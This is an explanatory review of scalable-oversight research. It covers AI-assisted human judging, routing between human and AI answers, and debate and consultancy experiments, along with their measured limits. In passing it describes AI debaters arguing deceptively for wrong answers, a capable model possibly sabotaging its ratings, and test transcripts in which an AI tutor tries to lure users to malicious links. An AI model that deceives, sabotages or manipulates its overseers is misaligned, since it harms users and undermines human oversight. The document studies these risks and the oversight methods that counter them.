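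The ten's scores also varied far more than those of the assisted participants. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answer and 6 for those who also received guidelines. The AI's answer may have pulled everyone's score towards its own, which helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. But the group of ten was small and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random, so the group's average could easily be several points too high or too low.

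The researchers hoped to teach a model what the best people had done. They trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 72 records of the top two performers' web research. They then had it generate similar research for new questions and judge the answers. It did no better than when they asked it the questions directly.

### Why research increased trust in wrong answers

After twenty minutes of research, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them only somewhat to tell the two apart.

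Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and give too much weight to information that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants knew that the AI was usually right, so they started out expecting its answer to be correct. A related problem is automation bias, in which people assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

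The participants' notes show how this happened. When they found nothing against the AI's answer, many took that as a reason to believe it. One person, who had struggled to understand a legal question, reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another worked through the guidelines, got results that matched the AI's answer, and took this as confirmation.

This reasoning can be sound. Suppose someone thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right and expects a search to expose half of all wrong answers. If the search finds nothing wrong, that person should become about 86% confident. Their confidence will rise in wrong answers that the search misses, but should fall sharply in those it exposes. If they judge correctly how informative the search is, the average log-odds they give to wrong answers (the logarithm of the odds, the scale the paper uses) should fall. The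 participants' average rose, which suggests that they overestimated what their searches would reveal.

The evidence that seeing the AI's answer caused this is weaker. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and easily found web pages may be misleading on those questions too. If so, people who had never seen its answer might have drifted the same way. Testing this would require randomly assigning some people to do the research without the AI's answer, but only the ten-person group worked without it.

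The guidelines also did little to protect participants from GPT-4's mistakes. Experts judged that 39% of the guidelines accompanying its 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, compared with 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Every wrong answer came with at least one useful guideline, but participants had no reliable way of knowing which one. People with guidelines trusted GPT-4's wrong answers as much as people without them did, and trusted its right answers less.

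Other experiments have found that extra information can increase trust without helping people spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants could see whether the AI's assessments of the car's photographs and specifications agreed. They followed the advice more when the two agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not predict whether the advice was correct. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised accuracy by 17 points where the AI was right but had no significant effect where it was wrong.

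### Why the result differs from 2022

Participants in Study 1 scored 55% unaided on two-option questions, which suggests that they knew only about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. The know-or-defer rule would then have given them 77.5%, 2.5 points above the model, compared with a gain of about 18 points on MMLU in 2022. Recchia and colleagues had chosen hard questions to make this rule ineffective.

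Participants' limited knowledge explains why they gained so little from their own answers. It doesn't explain why they did worse than if they had always accepted the AI's answers, which happened because they rejected correct ones too often. The 2022 participants may have had a better chance to learn when to trust the model, since they saw the correct answer after each of 100 assisted questions. In Study 1, people answered only four questions, and neither study's published procedure includes such feedback.

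In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect of feedback in the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed. Where participants learned the correct answers, human-AI teams scored on average 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the human and the AI. Without feedback, they scored 0.17 below it. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its advice, with teams scoring 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. Study 2 resembles the studies with explanations but no feedback, since participants read GPT-4's reasoning but never learned whether it was right.

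This evidence is suggestive at best, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, none varied it experimentally, and the averages with feedback were compatible with no advantage. Feedback also helps only when someone knows the answers, so an overseer would have to learn on questions that experts can check and then apply the lesson to questions that experts can't.

The relative strength of the people and the AI also matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that human-AI teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than the people alone when the people were stronger. In Study 1 the model started 20 points ahead of the participants, while on MMLU in 2022 the model and the participants had the same score.

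### How far the results reach

Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested two simple aids on two-option questions, mostly with non-experts, and did not test multi-round debates. They expect that confirmation bias could be weaker where answers are easier to check or the judges are experts. Poor guidelines may explain much of the result in Study 2, and limited effort may explain some of the result in both studies.

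They also knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges beat open consultancy with a frontier model. Their own consultants were 2023 models, which are far weaker than today's and so were easier to improve on.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found one way for people to improve on a more accurate AI. They built an AI that checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people working without it averaged 75.1%. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on only 60.5% of those, so people could improve on it while being much less accurate than they would need to be on the full set.

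The kind of help also affected people's accuracy. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, seeing its search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 61.5% without this evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. GPT-4's answers in Study 2 also included a verdict and the reasoning behind it.

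Jain and colleagues used a confidence cut-off to choose which sentences to decide by majority vote among people who saw only the evidence, and used the AI's verdict for the rest. This gave 91.3% accuracy, 3.6 points above the AI alone. Part of the gain came from pooling several people's judgments, and they chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

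## How much human judgment added to a strong AI across 1,886 questions

Jain and colleagues got better results than their AI alone by sending people only the sentences where its confidence was low, but they tested this only on fact-checking. Rishub Jain then directed a project to find out whether the approach works more widely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that on a much broader set of questions, the best combination of people and AI scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone.

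### Google DeepMind's case for combining people and AI

Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, argue that oversight research should aim for complementarity, their term for human-AI teams that do better than either people or the AI alone. People and AIs make different mistakes, so a system that picked whichever was right on each question would produce better ratings than either, and developers could use those ratings to train, test and monitor models. The system could collect human and AI judgments separately and choose between them, which the researchers call hybridization. It could also give people AI help before they judge, as chat and debate do.

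Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved in rating, even though AI raters already outscore them on many tasks. A model that is better than people overall may still fail on questions that people find easy. A mixed team may also be harder to fool, because a trick that works on AI raters may not work on people. A capable model might sabotage its ratings, and although people can do that too, institutions have long experience of guarding against human sabotage. Finally, human values change, and only people can confirm that an AI's behaviour is what they want.

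When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented the work in a December 2024 post, a commenter objected to the argument about values, saying that people answer questions about their values inconsistently and that a good enough AI could predict a human committee's verdict without the committee meeting. Sophie Bridgers replied that checking those predictions would still take human input, but accepted that people could do less if the predictions proved accurate. Her reply justifies asking people often enough to check the AI, but it does not show that people should rate everything alongside it.

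The larger study tests the argument about uneven ability. Unlike the arguments about sabotage and values, it could not hold if people never raised accuracy on questions with known answers. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that if AI alone consistently beats human-AI teams, "there is little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops".

### The questions, the people and the model

The 1,886 questions came from nine sources. The table gives accuracy on the questions that the researchers kept for testing.

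| Source | Task | People | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| BIG-Bench | Puzzles and reasoning | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| FACTS Search | Facts to look up | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| QuALITY, hard questions | Long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% |
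| Hidden Agenda | Spotting manipulation | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting false claims | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage | 42.2% | 57.8% |

In the last three tests, raters read a transcript and said whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, for example, an AI tutor may be trying to get a user to click a suspicious link. Hidden Agenda was the only test on which people outscored the strong AI, by one question out of 60.

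The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers asked it each question 20 times and took the most common answer. They also recruited 420 people through Prolific who had experience evaluating AI but were not specialists in the subjects tested. For each question, they took the majority answer of three people.

The "unassisted" people could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely entirely on AI. Some of their answers may have come from an AI, which would make their mistakes more like GPT-5-mini's and reduce the gain from combining their answers with the model's.

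The researchers dropped SimpleQA Verified from the combination experiments because the AI made almost no errors on it. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and the other 952 to test them. On those 952, people scored 49.9% and the AI scored 68.9%.

### Routing by confidence

GPT-5-mini gave a confidence score with each answer, and people rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers rescaled both so that, for example, answers with a score of 70% would be right about 70% of the time. The simplest routing rule took the AI's answer if the AI's confidence was above a cut-off and the human answer otherwise. A second rule switched to the human answer only if people were also confident enough, and a third only if they were at least as confident as the AI.

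The two stricter rules tied at 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions out of 952, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. On every other test, the combination scored the same as the AI alone.

A difference of four questions could easily be luck. The researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small. They had planned for at least 1,500 questions, enough to reliably detect the 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues got by routing sentences to unassisted people, but they used much of that sample to set the rules.

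### The ceiling

Routing chooses between two existing answers, so it can improve on the AI only where the AI is wrong and people are right. This was true of just 8.9% of questions. If that share holds for the 952 test questions, perfect routing would have scored 77.8%, and the other combinations follow from the two accuracies:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 41.0% | 8.9% |
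| People wrong | 27.9% | 22.2% |

People were right on about 29% of the questions the AI got wrong (c) and wrong on about 40% of those it got right (f). When only one of them was right, it was the AI about three times out of four. A router that switched to the human answer without being able to tell these cases apart would lose about three right answers for every one it gained. The best routing rules captured less than a twentieth of the possible improvement.

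Even a router with perfect information about what people and the AI knew would not have captured all of the 8.9%, because someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and no router can predict which guesses will be lucky. But people could contribute more than 8.9%. Experts would probably have corrected more of the AI's errors, especially in science, and good assistance could help ordinary raters do the same.

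### Why confidence did not find the right questions

Both the AI and people were often wrong on questions where the AI's confidence was low. The researchers picked out the questions with the lowest AI confidence, roughly the bottom tenth of most tests. On the 122 of these in the test set, the AI scored 37.7% and people scored 35.2%, so handing all of them to people would have lost three right answers. Routing low-confidence items to people worked in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task because people stayed fairly accurate on the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of those sentences, 11 points more than the AI.

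On the deception tests, the AI's confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers tried 39 confidence measures and checked how often each gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The best measure reached 81% on a sample from all eight tests but only 52% on the deception tests. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this because it does not change their order.

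This is unfortunate, because people and the AI seemed to complement each other most on deception. In Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts to coax out a researcher's email address that the AI had missed, while the AI caught suspicious links that people had missed. Routing by type of threat might therefore work better than routing by confidence, but the AI made only 15 errors on Hidden Agenda, too few to establish the pattern.

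### Showing people the AI's answers and delegating subtasks

The researchers tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. They then applied the routing rules to the assisted answers and used the AI's answer for everything else.

| Majority-vote accuracy | People's answers, 122 questions | After routing, 952 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people | 35.2% | 69.3% |
| People shown the AI's top two answers | 38.5% | 69.3% |
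| People given subtasks | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 68.9% |

In the first method, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The average individual's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions more often. The false override rate fell from 56.5% to 39.1%, while the correction rate rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a rise that could be due to chance. People matched the AI at these rates only because its accuracy was so low. With a model that was right 68.9% of the time, the same rates would give people an accuracy of about 50%.

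In the second method, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered them, and asked people for help where its confidence was below 80%. It then combined the answers. The method worked best for questions that require several lookups. On 20 FACTS Search questions, it scored 55%, compared with 30% for the AI alone and 45% for unassisted people.

It got all 17 deception questions wrong. GPT-5-mini had split the topic of each conversation into subtasks and left out what the raters were supposed to judge. In one conversation, a tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about gardening.

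On 16 QuALITY questions, delegation scored 62.5%, the same as GPT-5-mini when asked directly. GPT-5-mini had passed almost none of the subtasks to people during delegation. Delegation scored 25 points above unassisted people, so without the comparison with the AI alone, that gain could have been mistaken for a benefit of delegation.

On the low-confidence questions, all three routed combinations beat the AI when individual answers were analyzed (p < .001), although the raw gaps were two points or less. None of the differences was significant with majority votes. The researchers also found a tie-breaking inconsistency affecting 14 questions, so small differences in this group deserve little weight.

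### A follow-up with more errors to correct

Perhaps routing failed because the AI made so few errors that people could correct. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 questions from safety-related tasks that were difficult for models. Majority votes of people scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so perfect routing between them would have scored 78.0%.

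Real routing still did not improve the average score. The researchers tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing scored on average 0.3 points below whichever of the people or the AI did better alone.

People also contributed less when assisted. On questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 36.7% unassisted and 20.6% when they saw three candidate answers from the model. The study was not designed as a causal comparison, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

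One finding does support keeping people involved. Perfect routing between people and either Sonnet or Google's Gemini would have scored 78–79% on held-out questions, compared with 75% for perfect routing between the two models. The models' mistakes resembled each other more than they resembled people's, so a second AI would not fully replace people.

### How this compares with 106 earlier experiments

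*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below) and 0.64 above people alone. The 0.64 may be inflated, since the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias in favour of gains over people alone.

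Where people were better than the AI, combinations of the two scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone, but where the AI was better, they scored 0.54 below the AI alone. One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same design for different tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

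GPT-5-mini was 19 points ahead of people, so based on the meta-analysis, one would expect combining them to do worse than the AI alone. The routing experiment avoided this because it used a rule instead of a person to choose the final answer, and the rule kept the AI's answer on at least 93% of questions. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, people had the final say. Over-reliance cannot explain why routing gained so little, because the unassisted people never saw GPT-5-mini's answers. The gain was small because people correctly answered too few of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong, and its confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

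### What happens as models improve

Routing can add at most (1 − M)c, the model's error rate times the share of its errors on which people are right. If people still correctly answer 29% of the questions the model gets wrong, this ceiling falls from 8.9 points to 2.9 when the model scores 90%, and to 1.4 when it scores 95%. The ceiling could fall faster if the remaining errors are on questions that people also find hard, or more slowly if they are strange mistakes that people easily spot. Either way, the router has to find fewer useful corrections among more correct answers.

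As the AI gets stronger, assisted people can beat unaided people more easily, because they only need to defer to it. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) ask why a person should be involved at all in such a case, unless there are ethical or legal reasons.

Researchers can leave room for people to improve on the model by choosing questions that models still get wrong, as Shi and colleagues did. This is a sensible way to find out where people can help, but the resulting scores do not show how much people would add to the model's everyday work. This method also requires reliable answers to questions that the best models get wrong. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to collect, because they have to come from experts whom the models may eventually match.

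## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Debate researchers can test oversight without experts who know more than the models, because they create the knowledge gap themselves. They pick a question that anyone could answer after reading a particular story, then give the story to the debaters but not the judge. The researchers still know the right answer.

In the two best-known experiments of this kind, judges were most accurate after a debate between skilled debaters. But the strong model can be even more accurate if it reads the story and answers by itself.

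### How the debates work

Michael and colleagues developed the design with human debaters, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AIs. The main steps are the same:

1. The researchers choose a QuALITY question that every careful reader answered correctly and most hurried readers got wrong. They keep the right answer and the wrong answer that careful readers found most plausible.
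2. Two debaters read the whole story. The researchers assign each of them one of the two answers to defend.
3. The debaters argue in writing for several rounds. They can quote the story, and software marks the genuine quotes.
4. The judge sees the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story, and decides which answer is right.

The consultancy version has only one debater, the consultant, who defends the right answer half of the time.

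The design depends on verified quotes. Khan and colleagues used software to search the story for an exact match to each quote, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and told judges to trust only quotes that passed this check. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. In one test with an AI judge, accuracy fell when the debaters could not use verified quotes. It was much higher when the judge saw only quotes than when it also saw the arguments. Some of the benefit of these debates therefore comes from showing the judge useful parts of the story, and the debaters' arguments can make the judge less accurate.

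Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. The workers were most accurate when they also saw short extracts chosen by people arguing for each answer, and adding the arguments did not help. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), allowed up to five minutes and added rebuttals. Judges answered 72% of questions correctly with the arguments and rebuttals and 75% with the extracts alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

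Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked better because they could run longer, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not rely on skimming the story. Hiding the story also meant that judges started out close to guessing, which left them far more room to improve than judges who had skimmed it. In 91% of their debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

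### Results with human and AI debaters

Michael and colleagues used people as stand-ins for future AIs that argue well. They recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Judges could continue a debate for as long as they liked, but lost a few points for each extra round. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant.

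| Judge's accuracy | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 as debater | 78% | 80% |

The 10-point advantage with human debaters is only just statistically significant (p = .04). It is based on 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the researchers added the consultancies partway through the study.

GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human. This may explain why debate had no advantage with AI debaters, since an opponent is less useful when the judge can already detect the deception.

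Khan and colleagues got better debates from GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model. The model wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a second copy that had not read the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates lasted three rounds. The judges were either GPT-4-Turbo without the story or 21 people the researchers trained and selected.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
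|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People's unaided score comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, while their other two scores come from 47 other questions. The 28-point gain from debate may therefore be a few points too high or low, but it is far too large for a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions to be a likely explanation.

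The study also tested whether debate would keep working as AIs become more persuasive. When debaters got better at winning, the AI judge became more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more. The judge became less accurate as consultants got more persuasive. These results are the study's best evidence that debate could be useful with stronger models, and they don't depend on how accurate the debaters would be on their own.

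Training debaters has given more mixed results. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported on experiments at Anthropic that trained a version of Claude 2 to win hidden-text debates while also training the judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge who saw no debate. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find that training the debaters raised judge accuracy, by 4 points. Across their trained models, judges scored 77% with debate and 75% when they read arguments for both answers from consultants who never saw each other's work. The debaters' replies to each other therefore seem to have added little.

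### The model's own score

Khan and colleagues also gave GPT-4-Turbo the story and asked it the questions directly. It scored 92.5%, compared with 75.6% when it judged debates without seeing the story. Since GPT-4-Turbo was also the debater, 92.5% is the model-alone score (M) for this experiment, and 75.6% is the assisted score (T).

So accepting the model's own answers would have given about 17 more right answers per 100 questions than judging the debates. It would also have taken much less computation, since each debate required at least 96 drafts, 16 for each of six speeches.

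If the two scores come from the same questions, the judge's 75.6% also implies that its false override rate (f), the share of the model's right answers that it rejected, was between 18% and 26%. The rate was 18% if the judge corrected none of the model's errors and 26% if it corrected all of them. When the model is 92.5% accurate, a judge with f above about 8% scores below the model even if it corrects every error.

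The paper calls the score with the story "a reasonable upper bound" for a judge without it. The same idea underlies a measure that Khan and colleagues borrow from other research, the performance gap recovered:

(protocol − unaided) / (with the text − unaided)

The AI judge's scores give (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or 62%. Khan and colleagues report about 60%. This can look like more progress than it is, because a protocol that recovered the whole gap would only match the accuracy that anyone could get by asking the debater what it thinks and deferring to its answer.

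Human judges came closer. They scored 88% after a debate, compared with the model's 92.5%, and groups of them may have passed it. When Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six people on the same debate question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%. The paper does not claim that the groups beat the model, and the evidence for that would be weak. On 47 questions, the difference between 98% and 92.5% is two or three questions, and a vote among six people has an advantage over a single answer from a model. But the result does suggest that the model's score is not a true upper bound, since a judge who hears both sides can notice something that a single reader missed.

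Michael and colleagues also give an upper bound of 92.5%, but the match is a coincidence. Their figure is the estimated share of questions with a clear and correct official answer, based on the debaters' ratings after each debate. None of the study's four conditions had GPT-4 read the story and answer on its own.

### Why treat the model's score as a ceiling?

The hidden story represents what a future AI might know and its overseer might not. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that a good sandwiching experiment is hard to repeat. Researchers therefore use a reader of the story in place of the expert and a judge who hasn't read it in place of the non-expert, and test whether debate can bring the judge up to the expert's level.

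Cotra's version of sandwiching keeps the model and the experts separate. The hidden-text design gives the debaters the expert's knowledge, so the model is also the expert. The model's own score is then the target, and a judge falling short of it is like falling short of the experts on MMLU in 2022. It would also be odd to fault the judge for scoring below a reader of the whole story, since the researchers deliberately hid all but a few per cent of it from the judge.

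The model's score also depends on its honesty. GPT-4-Turbo got 92.5% by answering as well as it could, but a deceptive model could get any score. Asking an honest model directly is quicker and more accurate than holding a debate, but the researchers want a method that works when the overseer can't assume the model is honest.

In the original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debaters chose their own answers. Michael and colleagues instead assigned the answers so that one debater always defended the right one and the other a wrong one. This let them test whether the judge could tell the two apart. It also made debate and consultancy comparable, because the judge starts with even odds in both. Since the answers are assigned, the judge has no freely chosen answer to defer to.

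These reasons justify leaving deference out of the judge's options, but not out of the evaluation. A developer deciding whether to use debate can ask the model for its answer, even if the judges in the experiment could not. GPT-4-Turbo was mostly honest, so using debate in place of its own answers would have lowered accuracy by 17 points. Protection against a dishonest model may be worth that loss, but readers can only judge whether it is if they know how large the loss was.

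The experiments also give limited evidence about whether debate protects the judge from deceptive models. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters were models trained on human ratings, that such models tend towards honesty, and that debate might work less well with deceptive ones. Their debaters argued for wrong answers because a prompt told them to. Michael and colleagues warn that their human debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would defeat the method.

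Assigning answers is one way to guard against a dishonest AI. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argues that letting the AI choose its side can also work if developers train it to give the answers and justifications that people find most convincing. An experiment could therefore include a freely chosen answer without assuming that the AI is honest.

### When nothing is hidden

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, liked Khan and colleagues' paper but thought its abstract claimed too much. In an online discussion, he objected that debates about a story hidden from the judge are a narrow test, because the debaters and the judge are about equally clever and differ only in what they have read, while a future AI may also reason far better than its overseer. He had also heard of negative results on other tasks. He suggested readers should conclude that the researchers had found a case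 where debate works well, not that they had picked an interesting task and then found that debate worked on it.

Greenblatt wanted to see debates about, for example, physics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and nothing hidden from it. The researchers could then compare debate with just asking the judge to solve the problem. This baseline is available in real life, where nobody hides the evidence from the overseer. But it is the unaided score (H), so even Greenblatt wasn't asking whether debate beats the strong model. Greenblatt thought the paper's choices were probably reasonable, because few models at the time were clever enough to judge debates.

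Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, agreed that debate needed testing on other tasks and that the abstract should say more about the limits. He pointed to an appendix that describes the team's failed attempts before it settled on hidden stories:

- **The same model as debater and judge.** GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, including MMLU. Debate scored lower than the best simpler way of prompting the model on nine of them. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.
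- **Harder questions.** On GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40%, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case for the right answer.
- **A weaker judge.** Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4. On tasks such as MMLU, it did no better than when it answered by itself.

The first of these attempts did compare debate with the model alone. Its judge and debaters were the same model with the same information, so testing the judge without debate also tested the model alone. Debate usually did worse. Valentine thought that the transcript mostly added noise where the model already did well, and that the debaters had nothing useful to say where it did badly.

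The appendix also recommends comparing debate with consultancy when the debaters have extra information, and with the judge's own accuracy when the debaters are more capable than the judge. It recommends the strong model's accuracy as the baseline only when the judge is as capable and well informed as the debaters, which is the case that matters least for overseeing a superior AI.

Valentine did not consider the failures strong evidence against debate. The team had spent only a few weeks on these attempts and had not trained any models for them. In his view, debate could be useful for oversight even if it never helped a model improve on its own answers. Once GPT-5 was available, he wanted to see it debate before a GPT-4 judge with nothing hidden. If the debates did not improve GPT-4's accuracy on tasks where GPT-5 was much better, he would count that as evidence against debate.

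This is a fair test of whether debate can pass on some of a stronger model's ability. But debate could raise GPT-4's score and still leave it well below GPT-5's, which would make debate worse than deferring to GPT-5. A Google DeepMind study later in 2024 ran many debates of this kind.

Researchers have also used consultancy as a baseline on questions where judges have their own opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after a consultancy. Debate worked better than consultancy, but these figures don't measure how often the AI would have been right on its own.

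### Honest mistakes

GPT-4-Turbo answered 7.5% of the questions wrong even though it could read the story. These were honest mistakes, presumably caused by misreading the story or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A judge could improve on an honest model's answers only on these questions, but the published results don't report them separately.

Debate may do worse on these questions because both debaters are copies of the model, so they tend to misunderstand the same stories. The debater with the right answer then has to make a case that the model itself would reject, and may overlook the passage that proves it. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong and found that in 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly. But a debater that has to defend an answer may search the story more carefully than a model that is free to choose,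 and so find evidence that the model missed.

The researchers always gave one debater the right answer, which hides another problem. If the model had to come up with the answers itself, it might not think of the right one, and the judge would have to choose between two wrong ones. In his talk, Michael calls the question of how to handle this "a little bit underexplored".

Khan and colleagues could measure how well debate corrects honest mistakes without running new debates. They tested GPT-4-Turbo both as a reader with access to the story and as a judge without it, so they could count how often the judge was right when the reader was wrong. On their larger set of 400 questions, a reader error rate of 7.5% would mean 30 mistakes, enough for a rough estimate of the correction rate.

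Such a count could also show whether debate is a useful check on the model's answers, even though it is a poor replacement for them. Human judges were more reliable when they were confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. An overseer could accept the model's answer by default and change it only when a judge confidently disagreed after a debate. Whether that would beat the model alone depends on how often confident judges reject its wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones.

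## The 2024 Google DeepMind study and the error that a question about trust exposed

Valentine had wanted to see a strong model debate before a weaker judge who could see everything the model could. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a large scale at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate helped them little or not at all. The paper also reports the strong model's own scores but leaves them out of its main comparisons. A reader who tried to add them to those comparisons led the researchers to a mistake in their code.

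### Nine tasks and four judges

Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, played every debater and consultant in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. No people took part. The researchers sampled 128 questions for each of nine tasks, and every question had one right and one wrong option.

| Group | Tasks | Hidden from the judge |
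|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY, BoolQ, and GPQA with an expert's explanation | The story, article or explanation |
| Nothing hidden | MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, PrOntoQA | Nothing |
| Images | MMMU | Nothing |

BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. For each one, the judge had to choose between two short programs, only one of which computed the right answer. PrOntoQA consists of logic puzzles about invented facts. MMMU has university-level questions with pictures. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge these, because the other three models cannot process images.

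Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. For each speech, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive. In consultancy, the judge could question the consultant. The researchers ran every test question twice so that the consultant defended each answer once.

### Debate compared with the judge alone

Debate beat consultancy in all three groups. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

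On the hidden-text tasks, three of the four judges were also more accurate after a debate than when they answered without help, while Gemma 7B did not improve. But all four, even the weaker models, did best when they read the text themselves.

The results were much less encouraging when nothing was hidden:

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
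| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = .037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Only one of the two remaining judges showed a gain, and its p-value of .037 is weak evidence because the researchers made several such comparisons. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference (p = .11).

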